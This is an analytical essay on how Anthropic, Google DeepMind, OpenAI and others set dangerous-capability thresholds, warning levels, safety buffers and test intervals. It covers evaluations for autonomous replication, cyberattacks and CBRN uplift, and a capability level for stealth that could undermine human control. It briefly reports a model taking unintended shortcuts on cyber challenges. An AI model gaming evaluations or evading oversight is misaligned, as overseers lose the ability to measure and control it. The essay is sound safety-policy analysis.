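The definition of the threshold separately covered part of the elicitation gap. A model counted as dangerous if it could do the harmful task after extra work costing less than 1 per cent of what its training cost. This was a substantial allowance, since Davidson and colleagues found cheap techniques that each improved performance more than a five-fold increase in training compute would. But techniques invented after a test would still use up some of the six-fold buffer.

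Anthropic expected the rules to become stricter as models became more dangerous. It suggested that higher levels might need tests at every twofold increase, or a larger buffer to allow for rapid improvements in elicitation.

### How many months six-fold lasted

Effective compute grows through larger training runs and better algorithms, and the two rates multiply. Anthropic's current policy includes an illustrative example in which each contributes a three-fold gain, or nine-fold together. Epoch AI's estimates from 2024 were higher, with training compute growing four to five times a year and algorithms becoming about three times as efficient, for combined growth of 12 to 15 times a year.

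| Annual growth in effective compute | Time to use six-fold | Time to use four-fold | Time left for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold (Anthropic's example) | 9.8 months | 7.6 months | 2.2 months |
| 15-fold (top of Epoch AI's range) | 7.9 months | 6.1 months | 1.8 months |
| 81-fold (Anthropic's example at twice the pace) | 4.9 months | 3.8 months | 1.1 months |
| 1,000-fold | 3.1 months | 2.4 months | 0.7 months |

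The last row shows roughly the rate that Anthropic used in 2024 to define a "dramatic acceleration" in AI development, one of the dangers it was testing for. If development had accelerated that much, the buffer would have lasted about three months.

The table assumes steady growth, but a company's effective compute rises in steps as it trains larger models. Suppose the last model was just below the warning level, and the next run will use 12 times as much compute, spread evenly over 90 days with the same algorithms. The run reaches four times the last model's compute on day 30 and six times, where the capability threshold lies, on day 45, so testers have 15 days. Anthropic later set a target of about a month for this kind of testing.

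That example treats a half-trained model as equivalent to a smaller finished one, which may be wrong. Anthropic warned that performance might not rise in proportion to compute during training, and that a half-trained model would lack some of the fine-tuning that brings out its abilities. Anthropic relied on the buffer to cover this uncertainty too.

The three-month rule was often the stricter one. If effective compute grows steadily at nine-fold a year, it increases only 1.7 times in three months, so a test would happen long before the four-fold mark. The compute rule mattered most during a large training run, when a model could pass that mark within weeks.

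### Turning compute into a test score

To apply a six-fold margin, a developer has to decide which test score corresponds to a model six-fold below the threshold. Anthropic listed five tasks as placeholders for the tests it would eventually use to check whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help. The tasks, each meant to take an expert two to eight hours, included breaking into a deliberately vulnerable server and adding a feature to web software.

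A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and Anthropic budgeted up to about $1,000 for each attempt. Passing at least half of the five tasks, meaning three, triggered the warning. Anthropic described the 50 per cent mark as conservative and said it implemented the safety buffer, but gave no calculation showing that a model scoring 50 per cent was six-fold below the dangerous level.

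The rule could also miss a model by chance. If all five tasks are equally hard and the attempts are independent, the chance of a warning rises steeply with the model's success rate:

| Chance of success on each attempt | Chance of passing a given task | Chance of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

Anthropic counted one success in ten as a pass because it expected that a model with a 10 per cent success rate could easily be improved to succeed much more often. Yet a model with exactly that rate would fail to trigger the warning almost a quarter of the time. More tasks would have made the result more reliable, but one round of ten attempts at each of the five tasks could already cost up to $50,000 in computing.

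### Two-fold at OpenAI, six-fold at Google DeepMind

OpenAI chose a shorter interval in December 2023. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, it promised to evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*).

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had the longest testing interval of the three. The company aimed to test after every six-fold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It also promised an adequate safety buffer but didn't specify its size.

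| Company | Interval in effective compute | Tests in a run that reaches 16 times the last tested level | What the interval leaves of a six-fold buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2-fold | 4 | 3-fold |
| Anthropic | 4-fold | 2 | 1.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 6-fold | 1 | Nothing |

Google DeepMind would therefore have needed a larger buffer than Anthropic's, at least for a single large run. OpenAI could have used a smaller one, but it would have had to test twice as often as Anthropic. If a full round of tests takes a month, four rounds in a three-month training run would overlap unless the company used quicker tests or paused training for each round.

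None of the companies explained why its multiple was the right one. Anthropic explained only why the buffer should exceed the interval. The same reasoning would support a three-fold buffer with a two-fold interval, or a nine-fold buffer with a six-fold interval.

### The Claude 3 Opus tests

Anthropic applied its policy to Claude 3 Opus, the most capable model it released in early 2024. Its report on the tests distinguished "red lines", the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, from "yellow lines", test results that served as warning levels. A yellow-line test was meant to be easier to run than a full test of the red line, and any model that failed it should also fail the full test.

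Testers could build such a test by removing a step from the original task, which was to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service. They could leave out registering a web address that looked like the real one, since few convincing misspellings are available. A model that couldn't complete the shorter task would presumably fail the longer one too.

For autonomy, the yellow line was success on at least half of five tasks, with ten attempts at each. Claude 3 Opus did not reach this line or the yellow lines for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

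Anthropic's teams also informally estimated the effect of spending another three months improving elicitation, with no further pretraining (the main stage of training). They put the chance of passing the autonomy line at about 30 per cent, at least one of the weapons lines at 30 per cent, and the cyber lines at 5 per cent. These estimates imply that the chance of at least one warning was between 30 and 65 per cent, depending on how far the outcomes overlapped, or 53 per cent if they were independent.

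These were the chances that a model would reach a warning level, which is set below the dangerous level. One of the Anthropic employees who contributed to the estimates cautioned that he had been thinking of Anthropic's next round of tests, whose design was still uncertain. Even so, the estimates suggest that elicitation alone could take a model past a warning level within a single three-month interval, without any increase in training compute.

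A reader asked Anthropic how high such a forecast would have to be before the company treated the line as already crossed. An employee replied that a forecast should not trigger a pause, because yellow lines already left a margin and staff might be tempted to lower their estimates if they knew a high one would stop work. That concern is reasonable, but without a forecast trigger the company relies on a test that its own staff expect to look different three months later.

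Anthropic later acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. An employee on the team that scrutinises the company's testing said that under-elicitation had been significant, but that Claude 3 Opus was far from the thresholds, so the risk of crossing them was low. The buffer had served one of its purposes by making up for a mistake in the tests, but nobody outside the company could check how much of it was left.

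### Threshold or warning line?

In October 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, accused Anthropic of misdescribing its own policy. He argued that the 50 per cent score on autonomy tasks had been the threshold itself in 2023, and that the Claude 3 Opus report wrongly presented it as only a yellow line. An Anthropic employee replied that only the terminology differed, because staff used "yellow line" for the score beyond which they could no longer rule out a dangerous capability, and the stronger safeguards applied from that point.

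The wording of Anthropic's 2023 policy helps explain the confusion, because a reader could reasonably take the 50 per cent score for either a threshold or a warning level. In the main text, Anthropic defined early signs of autonomous replication by a "50% aggregate success rate" on the tasks in an appendix, and required ASL-3 safeguards for a model with those signs. In the appendix, it described the same tasks as tests for warning signs and the same score as a way to implement the buffer.

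If a score of 50 per cent was the threshold, Anthropic needed ASL-3 safeguards before it could continue training a model that reached it. If the score was a warning level, the company could instead write a harder test, show that the model was still below the red line and resume training with its existing safeguards.

Another participant in the discussion compared the documents and largely sided with Anthropic. He read the policy's threshold as 50 per cent on a broad range of two-to-eight-hour tasks, and the report's yellow line as 50 per cent on five particular tasks. He concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy, but had either chosen a poor warning test or come to think the five tasks were unusually easy, without explaining this in the report. Stein-Perlman withdrew the accusation and apologised.

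So the dispute is not good evidence that Anthropic quietly weakened a commitment, but it does show that a precise number is of little use if readers can't tell what it measures. People who had studied the policy closely disagreed about whether 50 per cent marked the danger threshold or a point safely below it. The six-fold figure could not resolve the disagreement because nobody had specified how it related to the score.

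That month, Anthropic openly replaced the autonomous-replication threshold with a "checkpoint", a warning level at which it would test further and speed up work on safeguards. It explained in its list of changes that the capabilities it first had in mind would not require ASL-3 protection.

### Anthropic's policy from version 1.0 to 3.4

The second version of the policy, from October 2024, removed the six-fold buffer and the rule about using 1 per cent of training compute for elicitation. Anthropic would now fully assess a model when it showed a four-fold gain in effective compute on relevant automated tests, or when six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. It measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no better metric.

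Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with a requirement to argue that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold without surprising advances in techniques available to outsiders. Staff also had to forecast informally how much results might improve before the next round of testing. If they could not make the case, the company would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. If a model was only just below the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than a four-fold increase until ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

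This last option came closest to the old buffer, but it depended on one official's discretion. The four-fold interval itself lasted through both 2025 updates, as Anthropic confirmed in March and again in May. The February 2026 rewrite removed it.

| Version | Date | Changes most relevant to early warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Tests every four-fold increase and every three months, with a six-fold buffer |
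| 2.0 | October 2024 | Four-fold or six months; no fixed buffer |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two thresholds for AI research instead of one; no promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 security standard; same test interval |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No compute interval; Risk Reports every three to six months |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | New working definition of automated AI research |
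| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Automated-research threshold revised again; reports may describe the position up to 30 days before publication |

The change in version 2.1 also reduced advance warning. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the tests for each safety level before training any model that needed the level below. It dropped this promise because dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups, and it committed to reconsidering all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

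The thresholds kept changing in 2026. In February, Anthropic set its threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. By July, reaching it required either models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or an observed or expected doubling of the rate of progress that plausibly came from automation. The company conceded that this threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic would have had to recalculate a fixed buffer each time the threshold changed.

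The Risk Report schedule sets deadlines for publishing an analysis, so it does not replace the old test interval. With six months between reports and a 30-day gap before publication, public information about a model could be seven months old when the next report appears. Anthropic reduces this delay by promising a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

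A year earlier, in February 2025, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had replaced the six-fold and three-month intervals with regular testing and with alert thresholds that have no fixed distance from the dangerous capability level.

OpenAI cut its risk levels from four to two in April 2025, when its second *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only High and Critical. Since OpenAI could release Medium models under the old rules, dropping that level removed little direct protection. But outsiders lost a rough scale on which they could have seen a model move from Low to Medium before it reached High.

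### Rushed tests and immature science

Anthropic gave different reasons for lengthening the interval between tests and for removing the buffer. It lengthened the interval because it had found that testing every three months "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over more thorough tests and better methods, according to its list of changes. The old deadline was also awkward because it applied to the end of a round of tests, and staff could not predict how long a round would take. Anthropic finished one round three days late.

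This is a good argument for a longer interval. A hurried test that misses a capability may be worse than a thorough one three months later, and Anthropic had already admitted to weak elicitation. But a longer interval normally needs a larger buffer, and Anthropic removed the stated buffer in the same update that doubled the interval. If elicitation had a 30 per cent chance of taking a model past a warning level in each three-month period, the chance over six months would be 51 per cent.

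Anthropic removed the buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough "to make confident predictions about the precise buffer" it should require. The weak link between six times the compute and the 50 per cent score supports this reasoning. Anthropic also feared that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or give warnings far too early, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

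A company that can't tell whether it needs a four-fold or a ten-fold buffer could still choose ten-fold, or publish the range and its reasons, so uncertainty about the right number does not show that having no number is better. The informal forecasts that replaced the buffer had a similar weakness. Anthropic hoped to improve them until staff could rely on them to judge risk, which implies that staff could not yet do so in 2024.

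The 2026 rewrite, which dropped Anthropic's unconditional promise to pause, had more to do with competition than with measurement. But Anthropic also thought AI was developing too fast to specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Without a guaranteed pause, the original six-fold buffer would no longer have been enough anyway.

### What outsiders could check

Critics thought the second version made Anthropic less accountable. A researcher at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, argued that the company had moved from precise definitions to general aims and was asking the public to trust it. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the company gained experience. He also worried that without fixed scores the company could shift its thresholds as models improved, especially under commercial pressure.

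Stein-Perlman agreed that the new policy was vaguer but doubted that the old one had been as precise as SaferAI suggested, since its five autonomy tasks were only examples. He also noticed that the new schedule's six months was not a firm limit, because Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether a model needed a full assessment without saying how often. At first he also regretted the loss of detailed security measures. Another reader replied that the new standard was more specific about which attackers Anthropic had to defend against and how it would check its defences. Stein-Perlman then came to prefer broader commitments, reasoning that nobody yet knew which measures would work best, though he thought strong ones would need outside auditors.

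Some of the original numbers were easier for outsiders to check than others. To check the four-fold rule, an outsider would have needed to know each model's effective compute, and companies generally keep the size and cost of their models secret. The six-fold buffer was even harder to check, because Anthropic itself could not measure it directly. To check the three-month deadline, an outsider would have needed only two dates. This is also the rule that Anthropic is known to have broken, by three days. If the company had promised only to test "routinely", nobody could have identified that delay as a breach.

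Fixed rules can also encourage a company to meet the letter of a requirement and ignore its purpose. When OpenAI published its first framework, Zvi Mowshowitz warned that a developer can easily satisfy a list of checks in a way that makes them worthless. A company could meet a three-month deadline with a quick test that poorly elicits the model's capabilities, and Anthropic feared its own deadline was encouraging something close to this.

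The case for dropping the six-fold figure is stronger than the case for dropping the deadlines. The figure was more precise than Anthropic's tests could support, and outsiders could not verify it. A deadline for starting each full assessment would have accommodated unpredictable test lengths and still given outsiders a date to check. Anthropic could have paired it with a minimum standard for elicitation, so that staff could not meet the deadline by testing badly.

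## Warning levels without a fixed distance

When Google DeepMind dropped its six-fold compute interval in February 2025, it removed the only published number outsiders could have used to estimate its safety buffer. Its warning level, the alert threshold, is now the point at which the company thinks a model could reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL) before the next full assessment. Other developers also have lower tiers, but none has said how far these are below the dangerous level.

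### How an alert threshold works

The process usually starts with a planned release. Under its April 2026 framework, Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first offering it outside the company, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers. For later versions of the model, staff look at general benchmark scores and features such as size, and may rerun some quick tests of dangerous skills. They repeat the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the model's risks.

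In a full assessment, staff run early-warning evaluations, giving the model the tools and computing time they think suit each threat. An alert threshold can depend on scores, expert opinion or other evidence. The company's glossary places this threshold "marginally earlier" than the CCL.

An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, which usually involves safeguards. The company may choose the exact safeguards only when a model reaches the CCL itself, because it can't always predict what will suit future models. Waiting makes sense for a classifier, which has to match the attacks people are trying at the time, but it would be too late for secure buildings or new chip designs, which can take years.

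Google DeepMind has no fixed assessment interval. The timing depends on when it releases models and on whether staff think a new version has improved enough to need a new assessment, so nobody outside the company can work out how far below the CCL the alert should be. If capability doubles every four months, the alert has to be at half the CCL when assessments are four months apart, and at a quarter when they are eight months apart.

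The definition also covers only growth between assessments, not the time needed to prepare safeguards, so safeguards that take six months to build could be almost six months late.

An alert does not commit the company to telling anyone, either. The company aims to inform governments if a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. In practice, it has disclosed alerts in its reports on new models.

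### How the response to an alert has changed

Google DeepMind has loosened its description of what follows a warning. In the 2024 version, the company said it would put further deployment or development on hold, or add protocols such as more precise tests, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. By February 2025, it said only that a response plan "may involve" a hold. The passages on response plans in the September 2025 and April 2026 versions do not mention a hold.

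The company has also changed how it responds when a model reaches an alert threshold while still far from the CCL. Under both 2025 versions, it might add assessments to show when stronger safeguards were needed. Under the 2026 version, it may instead update the alert threshold, provided it considers the risks acceptable.

Under the 2026 framework, the company still will not release a model that has reached a CCL until an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk. The company also recommends a level of security for the model's weights, but it can accept a lower level if it judges that adequate, for example because similar models elsewhere have the same protection.

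### Tracked Capability Levels

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) to version 3.1 of its framework for harm that is significant but not severe. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it by giving people with low to medium resources enough extra help to create a material risk of an attack that causes significant harm. The other concerns stealth and situational awareness, which could help a model undermine human control. Google DeepMind has no TCL for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation but may add more TCLs.

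The CBRN TCL and the CBRN CCL involve the same kinds of attacker but differ in the scale of harm. The company doesn't say how many deaths or how much damage separates "significant" from "severe" harm, so the distance between the two levels is as hard to measure as the distance between an alert and a CCL.

A TCL has firmer consequences than an alert threshold. After an alert, the company may decide that a model needs no new safeguards. If a model reaches the CBRN TCL, the company must judge, before general release, that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. At a CCL, it also needs a safety case, a reasoned argument, open to assessment, that the risk is acceptable.

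*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes TCLs because the company had previously tied its safeguards mainly to severe harm. TCLs add protection against smaller attacks, but they are not a reliable warning of larger ones, since a new model could pass both levels at once. They also have no alert thresholds of their own. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests to judge how near a model is to a TCL, but describes no response plan for a model that is close to one.

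### Which Gemini models reached an alert

Google DeepMind has reported alerts for two dangers, cyberattacks and CBRN weapons.

| Danger | Model | Google DeepMind's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Deep Think | Alert reached, CCL not reached |
| Cyberattacks | Gemini 3 Pro | Alert reached, CCL not reached |
| Cyberattacks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Alert reached, CCL not reached |
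| Cyberattacks | Gemini 4 Argon | Could not rule out that the model was approaching the CCL |
| CBRN weapons | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert reached; CCL at first not ruled out, later judged not reached |
| CBRN weapons | Gemini 3 Pro | Alert not reached under a revised method |
| CBRN weapons | Gemini 4 Argon | Could not rule out that the model was approaching the CCL for biological information |

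The cyber results up to Gemini 3 Pro come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The company and an outside partner wrote 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, that test separate skills such as exploiting a known software flaw. A model had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it. The Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Gemini 3 Pro used unintended shortcuts on two of its 11, but the company counted them because experts concluded that it could probably have solved them properly.

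A score of 11 out of 12 left little room to measure further progress. Google DeepMind had expected this and prepared 13 harder challenges that simulate complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, and the company took this as confirmation that the model was below the CCL. It kept applying safeguards against cyber misuse. The alert remained in force for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the model card quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

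A score of zero out of 13 is less reassuring than it may seem, because a model gets no credit for completing part of an attack. Suppose an attack has four stages and a model has a 30 per cent chance of completing each one. If the stages are independent, the model has an 8 per cent chance of finishing the attack at least once in ten attempts. If its chance at each stage doubles to 60 per cent, its chance of finishing at least once rises to 75 per cent. One improvement could therefore take a model from solving almost none of the challenges to solving most of them. Reporting how many stages each model completed would give earlier warning.

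Google DeepMind revised its method for assessing CBRN weapons risk between models. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, and for a time the company could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL. In September 2025, the company changed its framework to focus more on how much extra harm a model would likely cause in practice and less on capability alone. Under the new method, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold.

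Gemini 3 Pro seems to have been at least as capable in biology as earlier Gemini models. It did significantly better than they did on LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory research questions, with a notable gain over Deep Think in planning DNA cloning. Its score on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments did not change significantly. But specialists who tried to get dangerous help from it found that it mostly saved time, and that its answers lacked the detail an inexperienced attacker would need. The company kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

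Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for harmful manipulation or AI research. In a study of 610 people, it changed beliefs and behaviour more than written arguments did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro had. Its combined score on five AI research tasks was well below the alert threshold.

By October 2026, Google DeepMind was less confident. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the company's conclusion that it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" the CCLs for cyberattacks and biological information, as well as the stealth TCL. The company added safeguards and built a system to monitor AI agents and respond to problems. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers a trusted-access programme called Fairwind.

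The word "approaching" makes the finding hard to interpret, because a model that is approaching a CCL might be no further along than an alert threshold, or it might be almost at the CCL. In 2025, the company used the label "cannot rule out being at the CCL" for doubtful cases, and it treated those models as needing the CCL's safeguards. Mowshowitz found the table of thresholds confusing and complained that he often couldn't tell what the reported scores meant.

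### OpenAI's High and Critical tiers

OpenAI's lower tier, High, carries a fixed requirement that models reaching it have robust safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI can dispute whether a model has reached High, but once it accepts that one has, it can't respond merely by moving a warning level.

OpenAI's 2025 framework does not show how much time separates its High and Critical thresholds for AI self-improvement, because it defines them in different terms. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Converting the help of one engineer per researcher into a rate of progress requires a model of the research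 process.

OpenAI still needs a warning before the High threshold if it wants to avoid delaying a release while it builds the safeguards that High requires.

### Yellow and red lines in China

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. For each danger, the framework sets a red line at an intolerable level of risk and a yellow line as an early warning.

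The lines divide models into three zones. Developers can release a green-zone model as usual and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. The developer of a red-zone model should suspend development, deployment or both.

A technical report published the same month, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, applied the zones to models from Chinese and American companies. No model crossed a red line.

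| Danger | Zones assigned |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, uncontrolled AI research | All models green |
| Self-replication, strategic deception | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow not ruled out for most models |

When most models are in the yellow zone, the label doesn't show which are closest to the red line. A second line inside the zone would be more informative for persuasion. The biological result is provisional, since the researchers thought they needed to study in more detail how an attack might happen before saying more.

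This design separates the tester from most of the developers tested. An American company whose model is in the yellow zone can't move the line. But it also has no obligation to follow the Chinese framework, so the rating can inform but not restrict its decisions.

### Cheap benchmarks as triggers

A small developer may not be able to afford full dangerous-capability tests for models that are probably harmless. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, used a cheaper trigger in its 2024 policy. If a model scored above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, Magic would add full dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before developing the model much further or releasing it.

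METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that trail the leading companies, uses a similar sequence. The developer starts with low-cost evaluations and sets a general capability threshold and "pre-hazard" thresholds. A separate part for frontier models contains more demanding measures, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities. METR describes many of the template's details as placeholders, so each developer has to choose its own numbers.

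Anyone with access to the model can check a public benchmark score, and a company would find it hard to raise a published trigger from 50 to 70 per cent without anyone noticing. Google DeepMind also uses general benchmarks to decide whether a new version needs a full assessment, but it does not specify a score that would trigger one.

However, coding skill may be a poor guide to other dangers. A model trained on biology papers could provide detailed information about pathogens and still score 30 per cent on programming problems. A model could also reach the trigger score because its training data included the benchmark's answers, though that would cause a false alarm rather than a missed warning.

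Benchmark triggers work best for developers behind the frontier. If a company's new model scores about the same as a model that others released a year earlier, the company can look at how the older model performed in tests for dangerous capabilities and how people misused it. The developer of the most capable model has no such record, so it can infer much less from a benchmark score about what dangers to expect.

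### Raising a warning level after a model reaches it

One criticism of letting Google DeepMind move its alert thresholds is that a warning level does not constrain a company that can raise it after reaching it. Safeguards cost money and can delay a release, and the people who decide whether an alert was premature work for the company that would bear the expense and delay. Google DeepMind gives no test for deciding whether the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, and it does not require anyone outside the company to agree.

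One Google DeepMind model reached the CBRN alert. The company then revised its method, and a later model, Gemini 3 Pro, did not reach the alert despite equal or better scores on the published biology tests. The revision may have been correct, but Google DeepMind reported the later result only under the new method, so readers can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the alert under the old one.

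The company has also changed the CCLs. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's main CCL for help with high-impact cyberattacks required a model to cut the cost of such attacks at least tenfold compared with 2024 technology. By November, the definition required "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The new wording is closer to what people fear, but it gives outsiders no figure to check. If it is unclear where the CCL lies, they can't tell whether an alert threshold is too close to it.

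A model's distance from the CCL is also a poor reason to raise the warning level, because a timely warning should come while the model is still far from the CCL. In the earlier example with a 160-hour threshold, a two-fold elicitation gap and a four-month doubling time, the warning level was ten hours, so a model that has just reached it scores only a sixteenth of the threshold on the company's tests. If the company raised the warning level to 40 hours because of that distance, the buffer would cover four months of growth instead of the 12 months needed for the next assessment and the safeguards.

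In the company's defence, early tests are crude and need recalibrating. In early 2025, solving half of the 12 hard cyber challenges was enough to trigger an alert, yet a later model that solved 11 of them could not complete a single full simulated attack. Multiple-choice biology questions test knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack. If a company could never raise an alert level that had proved too low, every new model would trigger the alert, and companies would have a reason to set their first levels as high as they could defend.

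A ban on all changes would also stop a company from lowering an alert threshold when progress speeds up.

The formula for the warning level helps distinguish justified recalibration from raising the level for convenience. A company has grounds to raise the level if it learns that the dangerous capability is harder to reach than it thought, that its safeguards take less time to build, that progress has slowed, or that its tests miss less than it feared. A model reaching the level is not a reason to raise it. Google DeepMind's harder cyber challenges provided the kind of evidence that could justify a change, and the company kept both the alert and the safeguards in place while using them.

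A company could make later changes to its warning levels easier to trust by publishing the old and new levels, the reason for the change, and the new model's result under both. It could remain free to lower a level on its own but need an outside reviewer's agreement to raise one, similar to the outside approval required for high radiation doses at US nuclear sites.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 assessment that gave Google DeepMind 10 per cent for evaluation frequency, scored companies' published frameworks against criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. It did not measure how well the companies tested their models or whether they kept their promises. A low score is good evidence that a company has no written testing schedule that outsiders can hold it to, but it is not evidence that the company ignored a warning. Despite its low score, Google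 DeepMind kept its safeguards in place after both of its 2025 alerts.

Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction between written rules and conduct. He sees all the leading companies moving from fixed tests towards overall judgements. He thinks this can work in a company with a strong safety culture but fail completely in one that only wants to look safe. He considers the three largest developers' decisions reasonable so far, but complains that none of them is willing to commit to anything.

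## Safeguards switched on before a threshold was confirmed

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched four models without being able, at least at first, to rule out that they had crossed a dangerous capability threshold. Each time, the company began applying the threshold's safeguards before establishing that the model had crossed it. This is precautionary activation. Google DeepMind did much the same with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Of the four models, only OpenAI's Astra later received a firm finding on whether it had crossed the threshold.

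### Anthropic's warning in February 2025

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2, its baseline set of safeguards. The next set, ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training acquire and use CBRN weapons. In the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic judged the model still well below that threshold but saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3. It sped up its work on classifiers and monitoring.

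The biology tests behind the warning gave mixed results. On a 13-part virology task, the model scored 69.7 per cent. A score below 50 would have ruled out ASL-3 capability and a score above 80 would have indicated it, so this result was inconclusive. The model beat specialists on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that Anthropic had set as the threshold. Experts from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the model over three days and found errors that would have prevented a real attack.

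The test most like a real attack was a planning trial, which Anthropic ran once with its own staff and once with outsiders. Participants in both trials had 12 hours across two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other group also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

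Anthropic decided beforehand that an average score of 80 per cent in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 capability. It also calculated the uplift, the assisted group's average score divided by the control group's. Its threat analysis suggested that a real-world uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while five times or more would add significant risk. In effect, 2.8 was a warning level, and the range from there to five was a buffer. To be cautious, Anthropic applied a similar limit to the planning trial, even though writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out.

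Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an uplift of about 2.1. One assisted participant scored 91 per cent, but nobody produced a convincing plan without critical failures.

### ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

After that release, Anthropic decided to launch its next most advanced model under ASL-3 even if it had not yet shown that the safeguards were necessary. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explains that it wanted the safeguards ready before they were required and expected to need practice running them. The company switched them on when it launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called this the first real test of the company's policy.

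Anthropic had repeated the planning trial with the new model, using groups of eight to ten people, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). *Claude 4*, an online primer on the models, reports the scores.

| Model and participants | Control group | With Claude | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | 2.1 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic staff | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | 2.1 times |
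| Claude Opus 4 | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.5 times |

Anthropic considered the Opus 4 result "sufficiently close" to the limit of 2.8, which corresponds to an average score of 70 per cent. Trials with groups this small can't reliably distinguish an uplift of 2.5 from one of 2.8. If the ± figures are 95 per cent margins of error, the true uplift for Opus 4 could be between about 1.4 and 4.4. By the same rough calculation, the true uplift for Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have been above three, so the earlier trials had not clearly ruled out an uplift of 2.8 either.

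The trial also could not have shown the five-fold uplift that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. The control group scored 25 per cent, so even perfect plans from every assisted participant would have given only a four-fold uplift.

Expert opinion was mixed. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's report that specialists saw substantially more risk in parts of acquiring a weapon. But the model still made critical errors that would have caused many attackers to fail.

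Anthropic could act without resolving this disagreement because its policy put the burden of proof on showing that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, met that standard because it improved only modestly and did not approach the threshold.

The new safeguards included classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a preliminary limit on how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights. Anthropic admitted that its first attempt would almost certainly be imperfect. Anthropic might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

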